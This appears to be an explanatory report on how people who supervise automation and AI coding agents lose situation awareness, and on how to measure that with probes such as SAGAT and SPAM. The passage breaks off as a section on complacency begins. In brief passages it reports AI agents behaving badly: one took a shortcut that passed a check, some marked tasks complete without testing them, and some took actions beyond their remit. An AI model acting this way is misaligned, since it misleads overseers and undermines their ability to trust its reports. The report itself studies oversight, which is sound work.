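# Measuring Out-of-the-Loop Unfamiliarity and Automation Complacency in People Who Oversee AI Systems

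## What supervising automation does to the person supervising

Automation usually changes people's part in a task rather than removing them from it. A pilot, a control-room operator or a programmer stops doing the work by hand and becomes an overseer, responsible for noticing when an automated or AI system goes wrong and for intervening. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured the side effects of this change since the 1990s. Overseers can lose track of what the system is doing or stop checking it. They can also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and this may go unnoticed until they have to take over again.

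### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two copilots in the cockpit. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes the aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. The displayed speeds became incorrect, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. One copilot immediately said that he had the controls. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other said that they had lost the speeds. Up to this point, the copilots had done their job as overseers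 by noticing the failure and having one of them take over.

The pilot flying then raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and within a minute it had left the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. Its engines had responded normally throughout, and the original fault had cleared from the left-hand speed display after 29 seconds.

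BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that it faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. Neither copilot called for the procedure for that failure. Neither had practised the procedure or flying by hand at high altitude. Both had experienced the stall warning in a simulator, but at low altitude and in exercises where they knew it was coming. The pilot flying had 2,936 flight hours, but the 61 hours he had logged in the previous thirty days included only one landing and two take-offs.

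Automation may not explain all of this. The stall warning was confusing because the computers discard readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, so the alarm stopped when the aircraft was slowest and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. An instrument that suggests a pitch angle may have encouraged him to pull up. Other crews in similar incidents had also taken the stall warning for a false alarm. The case does show rather clearly that an observer could have learned little by watching the pilots beforehand, because they would have looked attentive even a minute before the disconnection. The copilots had been discussing the turbulence, adjusting the weather radar and steering around cloud, and the investigators found no fault with how they had managed the flight path up to that point.

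### Bainbridge's ironies

The general problem predates the crash. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in a few pages, mainly for industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

- Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
- The rest includes stepping in when something abnormal happens, which takes more skill than the routine work did.
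- People keep skill and knowledge only by using them, and the routine work was where they used them.
- So the operator gets the hardest part of the job and loses the practice that it requires.

Bainbridge's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which she defends separately for manual and cognitive skills. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level quickly and with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent years watching may now control the plant like a novice. Worse, such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

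Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a sense of what the process is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. An overseer who must take over in seconds has no time to do this. Bainbridge also remarks that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

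Bainbridge argues that an overseer cannot be relied on just to watch a system and call an expert when something looks wrong. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An overseer also cannot check each decision as it comes when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables. The overseer can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the designers brought in the computer because they thought human judgement inadequate for the job.

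The paper is an argument supported by some evidence, and it reports no new experiment. Its half-hour limit transfers less well to AI oversight because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, unlike the screen of a programmer whose AI tool is rewriting forty files. The prediction that more automation leaves people worse prepared has held up reasonably well. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens cites a meta-analysis in support of what he calls the lumberjack analogy ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"), which holds that the more of a task the automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. There are exceptions. In a process-control experiment from 2002, people coped better with a total breakdown when the automation had been acting on its own, subject to their veto, than when it had only advised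 them. They had apparently spent more time cross-checking it. Time pressure differed between the groups, so the result is hard to interpret, but it is a reason to measure the overseer's condition directly instead of inferring it from the degree of automation alone.

### Awareness, skill, checking and weighing

Measurement requires terms with distinct meanings, and researchers do not always keep them distinct. The basic term is situation awareness. The usual model, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). On flight 447, the copilots perceived that the airspeed readings were gone but did not understand that the aircraft was stalling. During the climb, they also had not foreseen how quickly it would leave its flight envelope.

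Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is the loss of situation awareness that comes from supervising a task instead of doing it. Some definitions also include loss of skill. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation requires, so that the overseer misses its failures or notices them late. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without weighing the other available evidence.

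*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulator that is useful for telling these effects apart. Participants supervised the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which automatically regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine malfunctions could occur, including a leaking valve, a blocked valve and a defective sensor. An alarm announced each one, and for some participants an automated aid also named the cause and recommended a repair. To verify the diagnosis, participants had to click open the relevant readings, usually two to four, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The repair took a minute, during which the participant had to control the affected subsystem by hand unless the aid did so.

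Suppose now that an oxygen valve starts to leak.

Suppose first that the alarm fails to sound. An overseer who has stopped checking the readings because they have been normal for weeks will not see the oxygen fall. This is complacency if the situation called for occasional checks.

In the next case, the alarm works but the aid wrongly gives a blocked valve as the cause. An overseer shows automation bias by ordering the valve repaired when readings that contradict the diagnosis are one click away.

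When the aid breaks down, a third and a fourth overseer are both out of the loop, but they have lost different abilities. The third diligently opens every reading but cannot tell a leak from a bad sensor or say how long the oxygen will last. The fourth recognises the leak and orders the right repair but cannot hold the oxygen level steady by hand for sixty seconds.

Someone may follow an aid's bad advice because they never opened the readings, or because they saw that the readings contradicted it and sided with the aid anyway. Only the second is a bias in the ordinary sense of weighing evidence badly. The first looks a good deal like complacency, as Manzey and colleagues point out. In two earlier studies with this simulator, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, and most of those who did so had not checked it properly. In their own experiments, some people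 opened the right reading but failed to take it in, and a record of clicks would count them as having checked.

Sources also disagree about what being out of the loop means. Wickens ties it to a loss of awareness at levels 1 and 2. He treats complacency and automation bias as forms of level 1 loss, and illustrates level 2 loss with an Air France crash over the Atlantic (the slides date it to 2013, but he evidently means flight 447). Manzey and colleagues, who take the term from a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, also include the loss of manual skill.

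The choice of definition matters because a tester who asks the fourth overseer about the capsule will get only correct answers and, using the narrower definition, may conclude that nothing is wrong. Since the purpose is to find out whether somebody can still intervene, it makes sense to measure both losses and report them separately.

### What overseers of AI agents do

An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or use websites to pursue a goal that a person has given it. The model's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote and can inspect. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) explain that users of older automation delegated actions, while users of agents also delegate discretion, the judgement about how to do the task. An overseer therefore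 has to assess how the agent did the task as well as the result.

People supervise an AI agent by approving its actions one at a time, watching it as it works, steering it in advance, or auditing what it has done.

Approval works through permission prompts, in which the agent asks a person to approve a single action before carrying it out. In principle, this is the tightest control of the four. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others.

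Complacency means checking less than the situation requires, and some types of action, such as reading a harmless file, may require almost no checking, so the 61% is not a rate of complacency. The survey also relies on developers' self-reports. It does establish that careful behaviour in one part of the job is poor evidence of careful behaviour in another, so a test of code review cannot replace a test of approvals.

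Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they make these decisions. Participants weighed the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. They understood the agent mainly through visible evidence such as outputs, changes and logs, and were much less sure what it did out of view. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit.

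Of the ways to oversee an agent, watching it in real time is the most similar to what pilots and plant operators do, and developers seem to do it least. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely monitored agents during a run. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Some relied on rough cues, such as a run that took suspiciously long. The interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little reason to watch. We can't tell from these interviews whether people watch more when an agent works for hours.

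Watching can work when the overseer knows what to look at. At the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, one task required an agent to classify the leg movements of a walking fly. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, checked a simple plot of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and if they do not, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss an indexing error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and if an agent confuses them, it attaches every label to the neighbouring video frame while the plot still looks fine.

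The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed steered the agent before it started work by writing standing instructions, blocking certain commands, drafting plans with it and splitting large tasks into small ones. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist's account of supervising an agent that wrote cosmology software, describes stricter controls, with a ban on fudge factors and constant testing against an established reference program. The agent could write, debug and validate code quickly, but it did not question whether its whole approach was right. That remained the physicist's job, and it requires someone who still knows the physics. The paper acknowledges that it covers a single project.

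Developers discussed auditing afterwards more than any other form of oversight. In the fly laboratory, the team asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across flies. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Only a review of the procedure revealed the shortcut. Such reviews take a lot of work. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

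Developers respond to this burden with shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues list four: treating the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it did, taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas the developer does not know. The last is the most worrying if a person is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, because the developer relies on the agent where they are least able to judge it. One participant shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

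The interviews suggest that these overseers drift out of the loop in a way similar to pilots. One developer called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level" and had struggled even to change a font size. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) read the code after each run to keep a mental model of how it works. Among 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. These are worries and recollections, however, and none of the studies tested developers' understanding of their code against known right answers or took the agent away to see what they could do without it.

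### From looking to intervening

Passi and Singh hold that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing what it does, having control over it and intervening in time, and that the agent systems they observed emphasize intervention most. They argue that a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot follow what the agent has been doing or judge when to stop it. Control depends largely on the tool and the workplace, so if there is no way to stop the agent, a failed intervention is weak evidence about the person. Apart from control, the overseer's part is a chain of four steps, each of which needs its own kind of measurement.

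- **Looking.** The overseer attends to the system and to the evidence that could contradict it. Click records, activity logs and eye tracking bear on this link.
- **Understanding.** The overseer knows what the system is doing and what it will do next. Testers ask questions about the current situation. In a freeze probe they first pause the task and hide the displays (the standard method is SAGAT), and in a real-time probe they ask while the task continues (the best-known method is SPAM). Either way they need an answer key, a record of what was true at the moment of the question.
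- **Noticing a fault.** The overseer recognises that something has gone wrong. Testers can put a planted fault, a deliberate error, into the system's output. They then compute the catch rate, the share of faulty items that the overseer stops, together with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly stops. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and is of no use.
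- **Intervening correctly.** The overseer diagnoses the problem and does what it requires. In a takeover test the automation fails, or the testers withdraw it, and the overseer has to do the work.

The order is not strict. A supervisor needs understanding before a fault, to know what normal looks like, and again afterward, to diagnose the fault. The crew of flight 447 noticed the autopilot disconnection immediately but failed at the diagnosis.

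Measuring one link is not enough to measure the whole chain. Luck aside, the probability of a successful intervention is the probability of looking, times the probability of understanding given that one has looked, and so on through the four links. An overseer who manages each link 90% of the time, given the ones before, completes the chain only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A good score for looking therefore sets only an upper limit on how often that person can intervene successfully. A takeover test comes closest to measuring the whole chain, provided nobody announces the failure in advance. If the tester says when it is coming, as the instructors did in the copilots' stall exercises, the test skips the first and third links and measures only what the overseer can do once warned.

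## Writing, running and scoring situation-awareness questions

Asking overseers questions is the most direct way to find out whether they understand what a system is doing. Good results are weak evidence of understanding, because the automation may have produced them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared how well ten developers performed with coding agents and how well they understood the outcome. The two measures agreed for eight of them. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed only 31 but explained it well.

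To measure an overseer's situation awareness, a tester has to decide what that overseer needs to know, write questions that have a right answer, choose when to ask them and score the replies. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a good score that has little to do with the overseer's ability to step in.

### From goals to questions

The usual way to decide what to ask is goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed to go with her three-level model. The analyst interviews people who do the job well and works downwards:

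1. State the overseer's main goal and divide it into smaller goals.
2. For each goal, list the decisions the overseer has to make.
3. For each decision, list what the overseer must perceive, understand and foresee.
4. Turn each item into a question, and name the record that will supply the correct answer.

The analyst starts from goals, since people often look at a gauge or a window only because it is there. Published instructions for these steps are rather abstract, and two analysts may well produce different lists. The choice of questions therefore depends on expert judgement, even though the scoring that follows is objective.

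Skipping the analysis can lead to questions that have little bearing on decisions, as in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, a small study by Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026). Four software engineers used a coding agent to write a script that processed Excel files. They then answered questions without going back to the editor, and the researchers checked the recall answers against the working directory. None of the four knew how many functions the script contained, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on that number. It is more worrying that only two of them understood what the first function did.

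*The Work Behind Delegation* offers a ready-made list of goals for people who supervise coding agents. Its researchers watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had done it. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's classic account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns, and ended up with seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets, meaning the standing files that guide an agent's later work. They then analysed 102 Reddit threads and found three demands that run through several stages. Developers have to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, hold the code to a higher standard than merely working, and maintain their own understanding of it. The researchers picked the threads with the most material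 about supervision, so the commenters probably think about it more than most developers do, but this matters little for a list of goals.

Each demand leads to a decision and to things the overseer has to know:

- To keep the work in line with their intent, overseers decide whether to let the agent continue. They need to know what it has changed, whether any of that lies outside the task, and what it will do next.
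- To hold the code to a standard, they decide whether to accept it or send it back. They need to know which requirements have a passing test, whether the tests ran after the latest edit, and what will still be untested at the end.
- To maintain their understanding, they follow the work closely enough to decide whether to prompt the agent again or fix a problem by hand. They need to know how far the plan has got and what is half finished.

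Other jobs need different branches. In the *Hedwig* survey, ten of the 21 users worried about security vulnerabilities and nine about agents that work from outdated or incorrect context. Running several agents at once adds the goal of keeping track of them. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who work this way, most commonly with three sessions. These developers lost track of which session was building which feature, and missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. A test for them should include questions about which session has which task and which one needs attention now.

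### Eight questions for the overseer of a coding agent

Take a developer whose agent is adding account deletion to a web shop. There are four requirements. Customers can request deletion from the settings page, they can cancel within seven days, deletion removes their name and address, and their past orders stay on file for the accountants. The developer has told the agent to change only the settings page, the account module and the tests for these two. The agent has written a plan:

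1. Add a deletion button to the settings page and test it.
2. Write the routine that removes the name and address, and test it.
3. Write the code for cancelling.
4. Add a column for the request date to the customer database.
5. Test cancelling.
6. Run all the tests.

The tester pauses the agent just after step 3 and asks the following.

| Level | Question | Answer key | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
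| 1 | Which of these ten files has the agent changed? | Settings page, account module, order history, two test files | Comparison of the files with the starting version |
| 1 | Has any test run since the agent's last edit? | No | Times of edits and test commands |
| 2 | Which step of the plan did the last edit belong to? | Step 3, cancelling | Edit log and plan |
| 2 | Which of the changed files were off limits? | Order history | File comparison and the developer's instructions |
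| 2 | Which requirements have no passing test? | Cancelling; keeping past orders | Test results and a list that matches tests to requirements |
| 3 | Under its plan, what will the agent do next? | Add the database column | Plan |
| 3 | Will that step trigger a permission prompt? | Yes | Permission settings, under which database changes need approval |
| 3 | Which requirement will still have no test when the plan is complete? | Keeping past orders | Plan and the list of tests |

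An overseer who gets both the fourth question and the last one right has a strong reason to intervene, because the agent has edited the order history and nothing in its plan will show whether past orders survive. Someone who knows only which files changed may miss this.

The correct answer to the question about the agent's next step is the plan the agent stated, even if it does something else once the tester lets it continue. A learned model can depart from its plan, and an overseer who read the plan correctly should not lose a point for that. The tester can note the departure separately. The list leaves out the question of why the agent touched the order history, because no log contains a correct answer to score responses against.

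The answer key also has to be based on what happened, and an agent's own account of its progress is not a reliable source. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed the records of 45 real coding-agent sessions. Of 3,548 file changes that the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, so a key built from requests would include edits that were never made. The agents' to-do lists were much less reliable. Of 322 items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no test or other check between the edit and being marked complete. The researchers used rules to identify checks, and an audit found some errors in the results, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

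Testers should save the complete record too. In the same sessions, a tool that keeps only the latest two megabytes would have missed 48.1% of the data, and 42% of the sessions lasted more than a day. In such cases, "Which files has the agent changed?" has no reliable answer key unless somebody saved the starting version of the files. The raw logs need some protection, because 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys.

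Before using the questions, a tester should check that people cannot guess the answers. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues did this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Every student had different code, so the researchers used a language model to fill in question templates and write the wrong options. They gave 12 of the questions to two students who had not seen the code. The two students scored 38%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the wording evidently did not give the answers away. For the web-shop questions, a colleague who knows the project but did not follow the session could take the test. If the colleague scores 80%, the questions mostly measure knowledge of the project.

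Questions with several correct items need a rule for partial credit. If the question asks which files changed, one option is to divide the number of files correctly named by the number that appear in the answer, the key or both. An overseer who names four of the five changed files and one wrong file gets 4/6, or 67%. All-or-nothing scoring would give this person a zero, the same as someone who couldn't name any of the changed files.

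### Stopping the task

The standard freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. The overseer works in a simulator, and at random moments the tester freezes it, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation. The random timing keeps overseers from preparing and makes the freezes a fair sample of the whole session. Because the displays are hidden, overseers have to answer from what they already knew.

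Under the published guidance, testers should give people three to five practice trials and wait at least three minutes before the first freeze. They should freeze each scenario at least two or three times, three to six minutes apart, for no more than two minutes each time. Each freeze should include about 10 to 15 questions across the three levels. Fifteen questions in two minutes leaves eight seconds for each, which is too little time to answer a question that involves a list of ten files. If the questions take longer to answer, testers can ask a random selection at each freeze, which also keeps the overseer from rehearsing later questions.

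*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) is a typical recent example. Its participants worked alongside a robot while wearing an augmented-reality headset. At each freeze, the researchers whited out the headset display, paused the robot and told the participant to stand still. They asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, and each set had one question for each level of situation awareness. However, they tied the freezes to events, such as the robot crossing the middle of the room.

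Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, also chose when to ask their questions. They tested six experienced pilots who supervised fleets of simulated drones, and stopped each seven-minute mission during normal flight, during a loss of GPS, and during a loss of GPS while drones were returning to land. Choosing the moments guarantees that some questions fall in an emergency, which two or three random freezes could easily miss. But participants may learn that questions come when something goes wrong, and watch more closely at those times. A tester can get most of the benefits of both chosen and random timing by choosing which kinds of situation to cover and then picking a random moment within each.

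A coding agent is easier to freeze than an aircraft, since it can usually stop between two commands without harm. The tester has to hide everything that could reveal an answer, including the editor, terminal, conversation with the agent and version history. Noting what the overseer was doing at each freeze also helps. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* left the agent running while they did other work or watched YouTube, and treated this waiting as a normal part of the job. An overseer frozen at such a moment will probably answer questions about the latest edit poorly, which matters only if something needed their attention at the time.

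Studies of programmers more often put all the questions at the end. Balepur and colleagues had some students build a game with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions without access to their code, apart from the snippets that some questions included. Half were about what the code contained, and the rest were about what a piece of it was for and what would happen if somebody changed it. The students did not know that questions would follow. Agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They had also completed more of the game, so chatbot users may have got easier questions about simpler code, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how much each student had completed.

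A test given only at the end of a run cannot show that an overseer lost track of what the agent was doing for ten minutes in the middle and caught up later. This may be acceptable for somebody who reviews finished work, but not for somebody who is supposed to stop the agent during a run.

### Asking while the work continues

Hiding the display during questions prevents participants from looking things up, which overseers do all the time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) kept the code on screen while participants answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece. They had only two to three minutes for all four questions, which discouraged them from putting off their reading until the quiz.

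The Situation Present Assessment Method, SPAM, makes more systematic use of time. Francis Durso and colleagues developed it for air traffic controllers, who keep their displays and continue to work throughout:

1. The tester signals that a question is waiting.
2. The controller says "ready" when the work allows it. The delay serves as a measure of workload.
3. The tester asks the question and starts timing.
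4. The controller answers, from memory or after looking. The tester records the answer and the response time.

In SPAM, controllers answer with their displays in front of them, so most will answer correctly, and response time is used to distinguish between them. A controller who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to find it takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track has to search. Knowing where to look therefore improves a controller's SPAM score, whereas in SAGAT it is scored the same as not knowing the answer.

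The "ready" signal keeps questions from disrupting the work, but it biases the sample, because people can put off a question until things are quiet and may understand least when they are busiest. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes two more problems. A question can direct attention to information that the person would otherwise have missed, which may improve the awareness the test is meant to measure. And in unpredictable situations, experts have to write questions on the spot, which is a lot of work. For coding agents, a program could remove much of that work by using the log to fill in templates similar to those of Balepur and colleagues.

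With a fast system, the correct answer can also change before the overseer responds. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with about 5 for an adult reader. If the overseer takes twenty seconds to say "ready" and ten more to answer, the agent may have moved on to another file. The tester should base the answer key on what is true when the question appears and word the question to refer to that moment, or pause the agent while leaving the screens visible.

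### Variants and signal detection

Several groups have adapted these methods. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, based a real-time method called SASHA_L on SPAM. In QUASA, people judge statements about the situation true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. Confidence matters because an overseer who is confidently wrong has no reason to look again. In one QUASA study, people who rated their own awareness highly tended to be more confident and less accurate, which is a good reason to ask questions with an answer key instead of relying on self-ratings.

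SACRI, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, is a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. During a freeze, operators say how measurements such as pressures and temperatures have changed or will change. SACRI uses scoring from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two states apart from the tendency to give one answer more often. Suppose a coding agent has changed four of 20 files. One overseer identifies only one of the changed files and says the other 19 are untouched. Another identifies all four but also names three untouched files. Both are right about 17 of the 20 files, or 85%, but the first overseer missed three quarters of the changes.

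The solution is to count hits and false alarms separately. Let H be the share of changed files that the overseer calls changed, and F the share of unchanged files that the overseer calls changed. One common index of the ability to tell them apart is A′, which for H at least as large as F is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)).

A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The overseer who named one file has H = 0.25 and F = 0, and scores 0.81. The one who named seven has H = 1 and F = 3/16, and scores 0.95. The index ranks them correctly, but 0.81 seems high for somebody who missed three of four changes. Testers should therefore report H and F alongside any index.

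### How far a score can be trusted

A score based on few answers is imprecise. Suppose ten overseers each answer six questions, and 42 of the 60 answers are correct. The score is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 0.059. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the true score could plausibly be from 58% to 82%.

This calculation treats the 60 answers as independent, but a person who is lost will tend to get several questions wrong at once. If any two answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, the variance doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2) and the margin grows to about 16 points. Adding people would narrow the margin more than asking the same ten people more questions.

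Combining scores from different questions can hide changes in each one. If a new display raises correct answers about changed files from 50% to 70% and lowers correct answers about untested requirements from 70% to 50%, the combined score stays at 60%. A tester who reports only that score will conclude that the display made no difference, although overseers have become worse at the question that matters more.

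Similarly, as the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, the drone pilots' average score for awareness of the mission fell only from 0.76 to 0.70, but within that average, perception rose from 0.65 to 0.80 and comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The pilots seem to have become better at seeing which buildings had drones at work and worse at knowing how much of the work was finished. With six pilots this is only suggestive, but the average alone would not have shown it. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

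Scoring each question separately makes the scores less precise, since 60 answers spread evenly over six questions are only ten answers to each. A score of 70% then has a margin of error of 28 points either way. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% on a single question, a tester needs about 80 answers in each of the two conditions. Testers can get enough answers by choosing a few questions that bear on important decisions and asking them at many freezes and of many people.

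### Endsley's meta-analysis

Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (*Human Factors*, 2021) is the largest collection of evidence on these methods. It covers 243 papers and compares SAGAT and its variants with SPAM.

| | SAGAT and variants | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5%; 94% when researchers used SAGAT as designed | 64% |
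| Mean correlation with performance | .459 | .411 |
| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 (with other real-time probes) |

The 94% comes from 64 of the 152 SAGAT studies. In the other 88, the figure must have been roughly 79%. In some of those 88, researchers asked questions only at the end of a trial or combined all the answers into one score, and sensitivity was lower when they did. The lower sensitivity of combined scores fits the arithmetic above, because real changes can cancel out when answers are combined.

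SAGAT's sensitivity of 94% means that 94% of studies found a difference where the researchers expected one, for instance between two displays or between novices and experts. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test identifies, but the 94% figure does not mean that SAGAT identifies 94 of every 100 overseers who have lost track of the situation.

A test can reliably detect a difference between groups and still be a poor way to decide whether one particular developer may supervise an agent alone. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large gap and is about the size that Balepur and colleagues found. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the less aware group scores below a random person from the other only 71% of the time. The best possible cut-off would assign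 about 66% of people to the correct group, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A study with enough participants would still detect the gap almost every time.

There are other reasons to treat the meta-analysis with caution. Endsley invented SAGAT and, as sole author, judged which studies had used it as designed. Studies that find nothing are harder to publish, which would make any method look more sensitive than it is. Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020, after the meta-analysis appeared online, that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well awareness predicts performance. Even if the correlation of .459 is accurate, awareness scores account for only about 21% of the variation in performance.

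The finding on interference is more useful for choosing a method. Overseers have no other work to do while a simulation is frozen, but they have to answer real-time probes while working. Real-time probes can therefore interfere more, even though stopping the task looks more disruptive. With no harm in eleven studies, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 24%. A separate study in construction found SPAM, which uses real-time probes, less intrusive than freezing the task.

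### Reliability, and what the score stands for

A 2026 meta-review covered 14 systematic reviews, which draw on at least 477 primary studies and describe 38 ways to measure situation awareness. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. Its evidence that SAGAT measures the right thing (validity) comes from Endsley's own reviews, although many different researchers did the studies in them. The evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results (reliability) is weak. One review looked for evidence of reliability in five SAGAT studies and found it in two, both of low quality. The meta-review found no such evidence for SAGAT's variants or for real-time probes.

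One study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values from .373 to .723 for SAGAT. Alpha measures how strongly the answers to different questions correlate, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A low value is not necessarily a defect here, because an overseer can know which files an agent has changed without knowing which requirement it has left untested. It is a problem when someone uses the total score to judge a person. If total scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an alpha of .723 implies a margin of about 15 points around one person's score, and an alpha of .373 implies about 23. With margins this wide, a pass mark would fail some competent overseers and pass some who have lost track of what the agent is doing.

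The weak consistency is relevant to an old dispute about whether situation awareness is a single thing. In 1995, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". They also argued that a freeze can disturb the awareness it is meant to measure, because the questions prompt people to recall things and suggest what is important. Endsley's finding that freezes do not harm performance only partly answers this objection, because a question could change what people know without changing how well they perform.

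If Sarter and Woods are right, a total score has no clear meaning, but an answer to a particular question still does. An overseer who does not know that the agent has edited a forbidden file is missing something they need to know, whatever psychologists call the general ability. This is another reason to report results question by question. It also weakens any claim that an overseer with a high total will notice things the tester did not ask about.

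Other critics hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, displays and machines. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) applies this view to teams of people and AI. It argues that testers cannot measure such a team's awareness by dividing it into individual parts or by giving a test after the task, and points to methods that put an obstacle in the team's way and record how members notice it and coordinate their response. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns that treating awareness as a personal quality makes it easy, after an accident, to blame an operator for "losing" awareness that the displays may have made impossible to keep.

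This view is partly right for coding agents. Every answer in the web-shop example is in a log or a file, so a developer with an hour to review a finished change loses little by looking it up, but one with ten seconds to answer a permission prompt for a database change has to know it already. A tester can cover both situations by asking each question with the screens hidden, then opening the logs and timing how long the overseer takes to find the answer. Somebody who can't answer from memory but finds the untested requirement in fifteen seconds is much better placed to intervene than somebody who searches for five minutes and names the wrong one.

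## Measuring how much the overseer checks against how much is needed

A developer who could find the untested requirement in fifteen seconds still has to open the test results. After weeks of sound work from the agent, they may no longer bother. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, set three conditions for calling this complacency:

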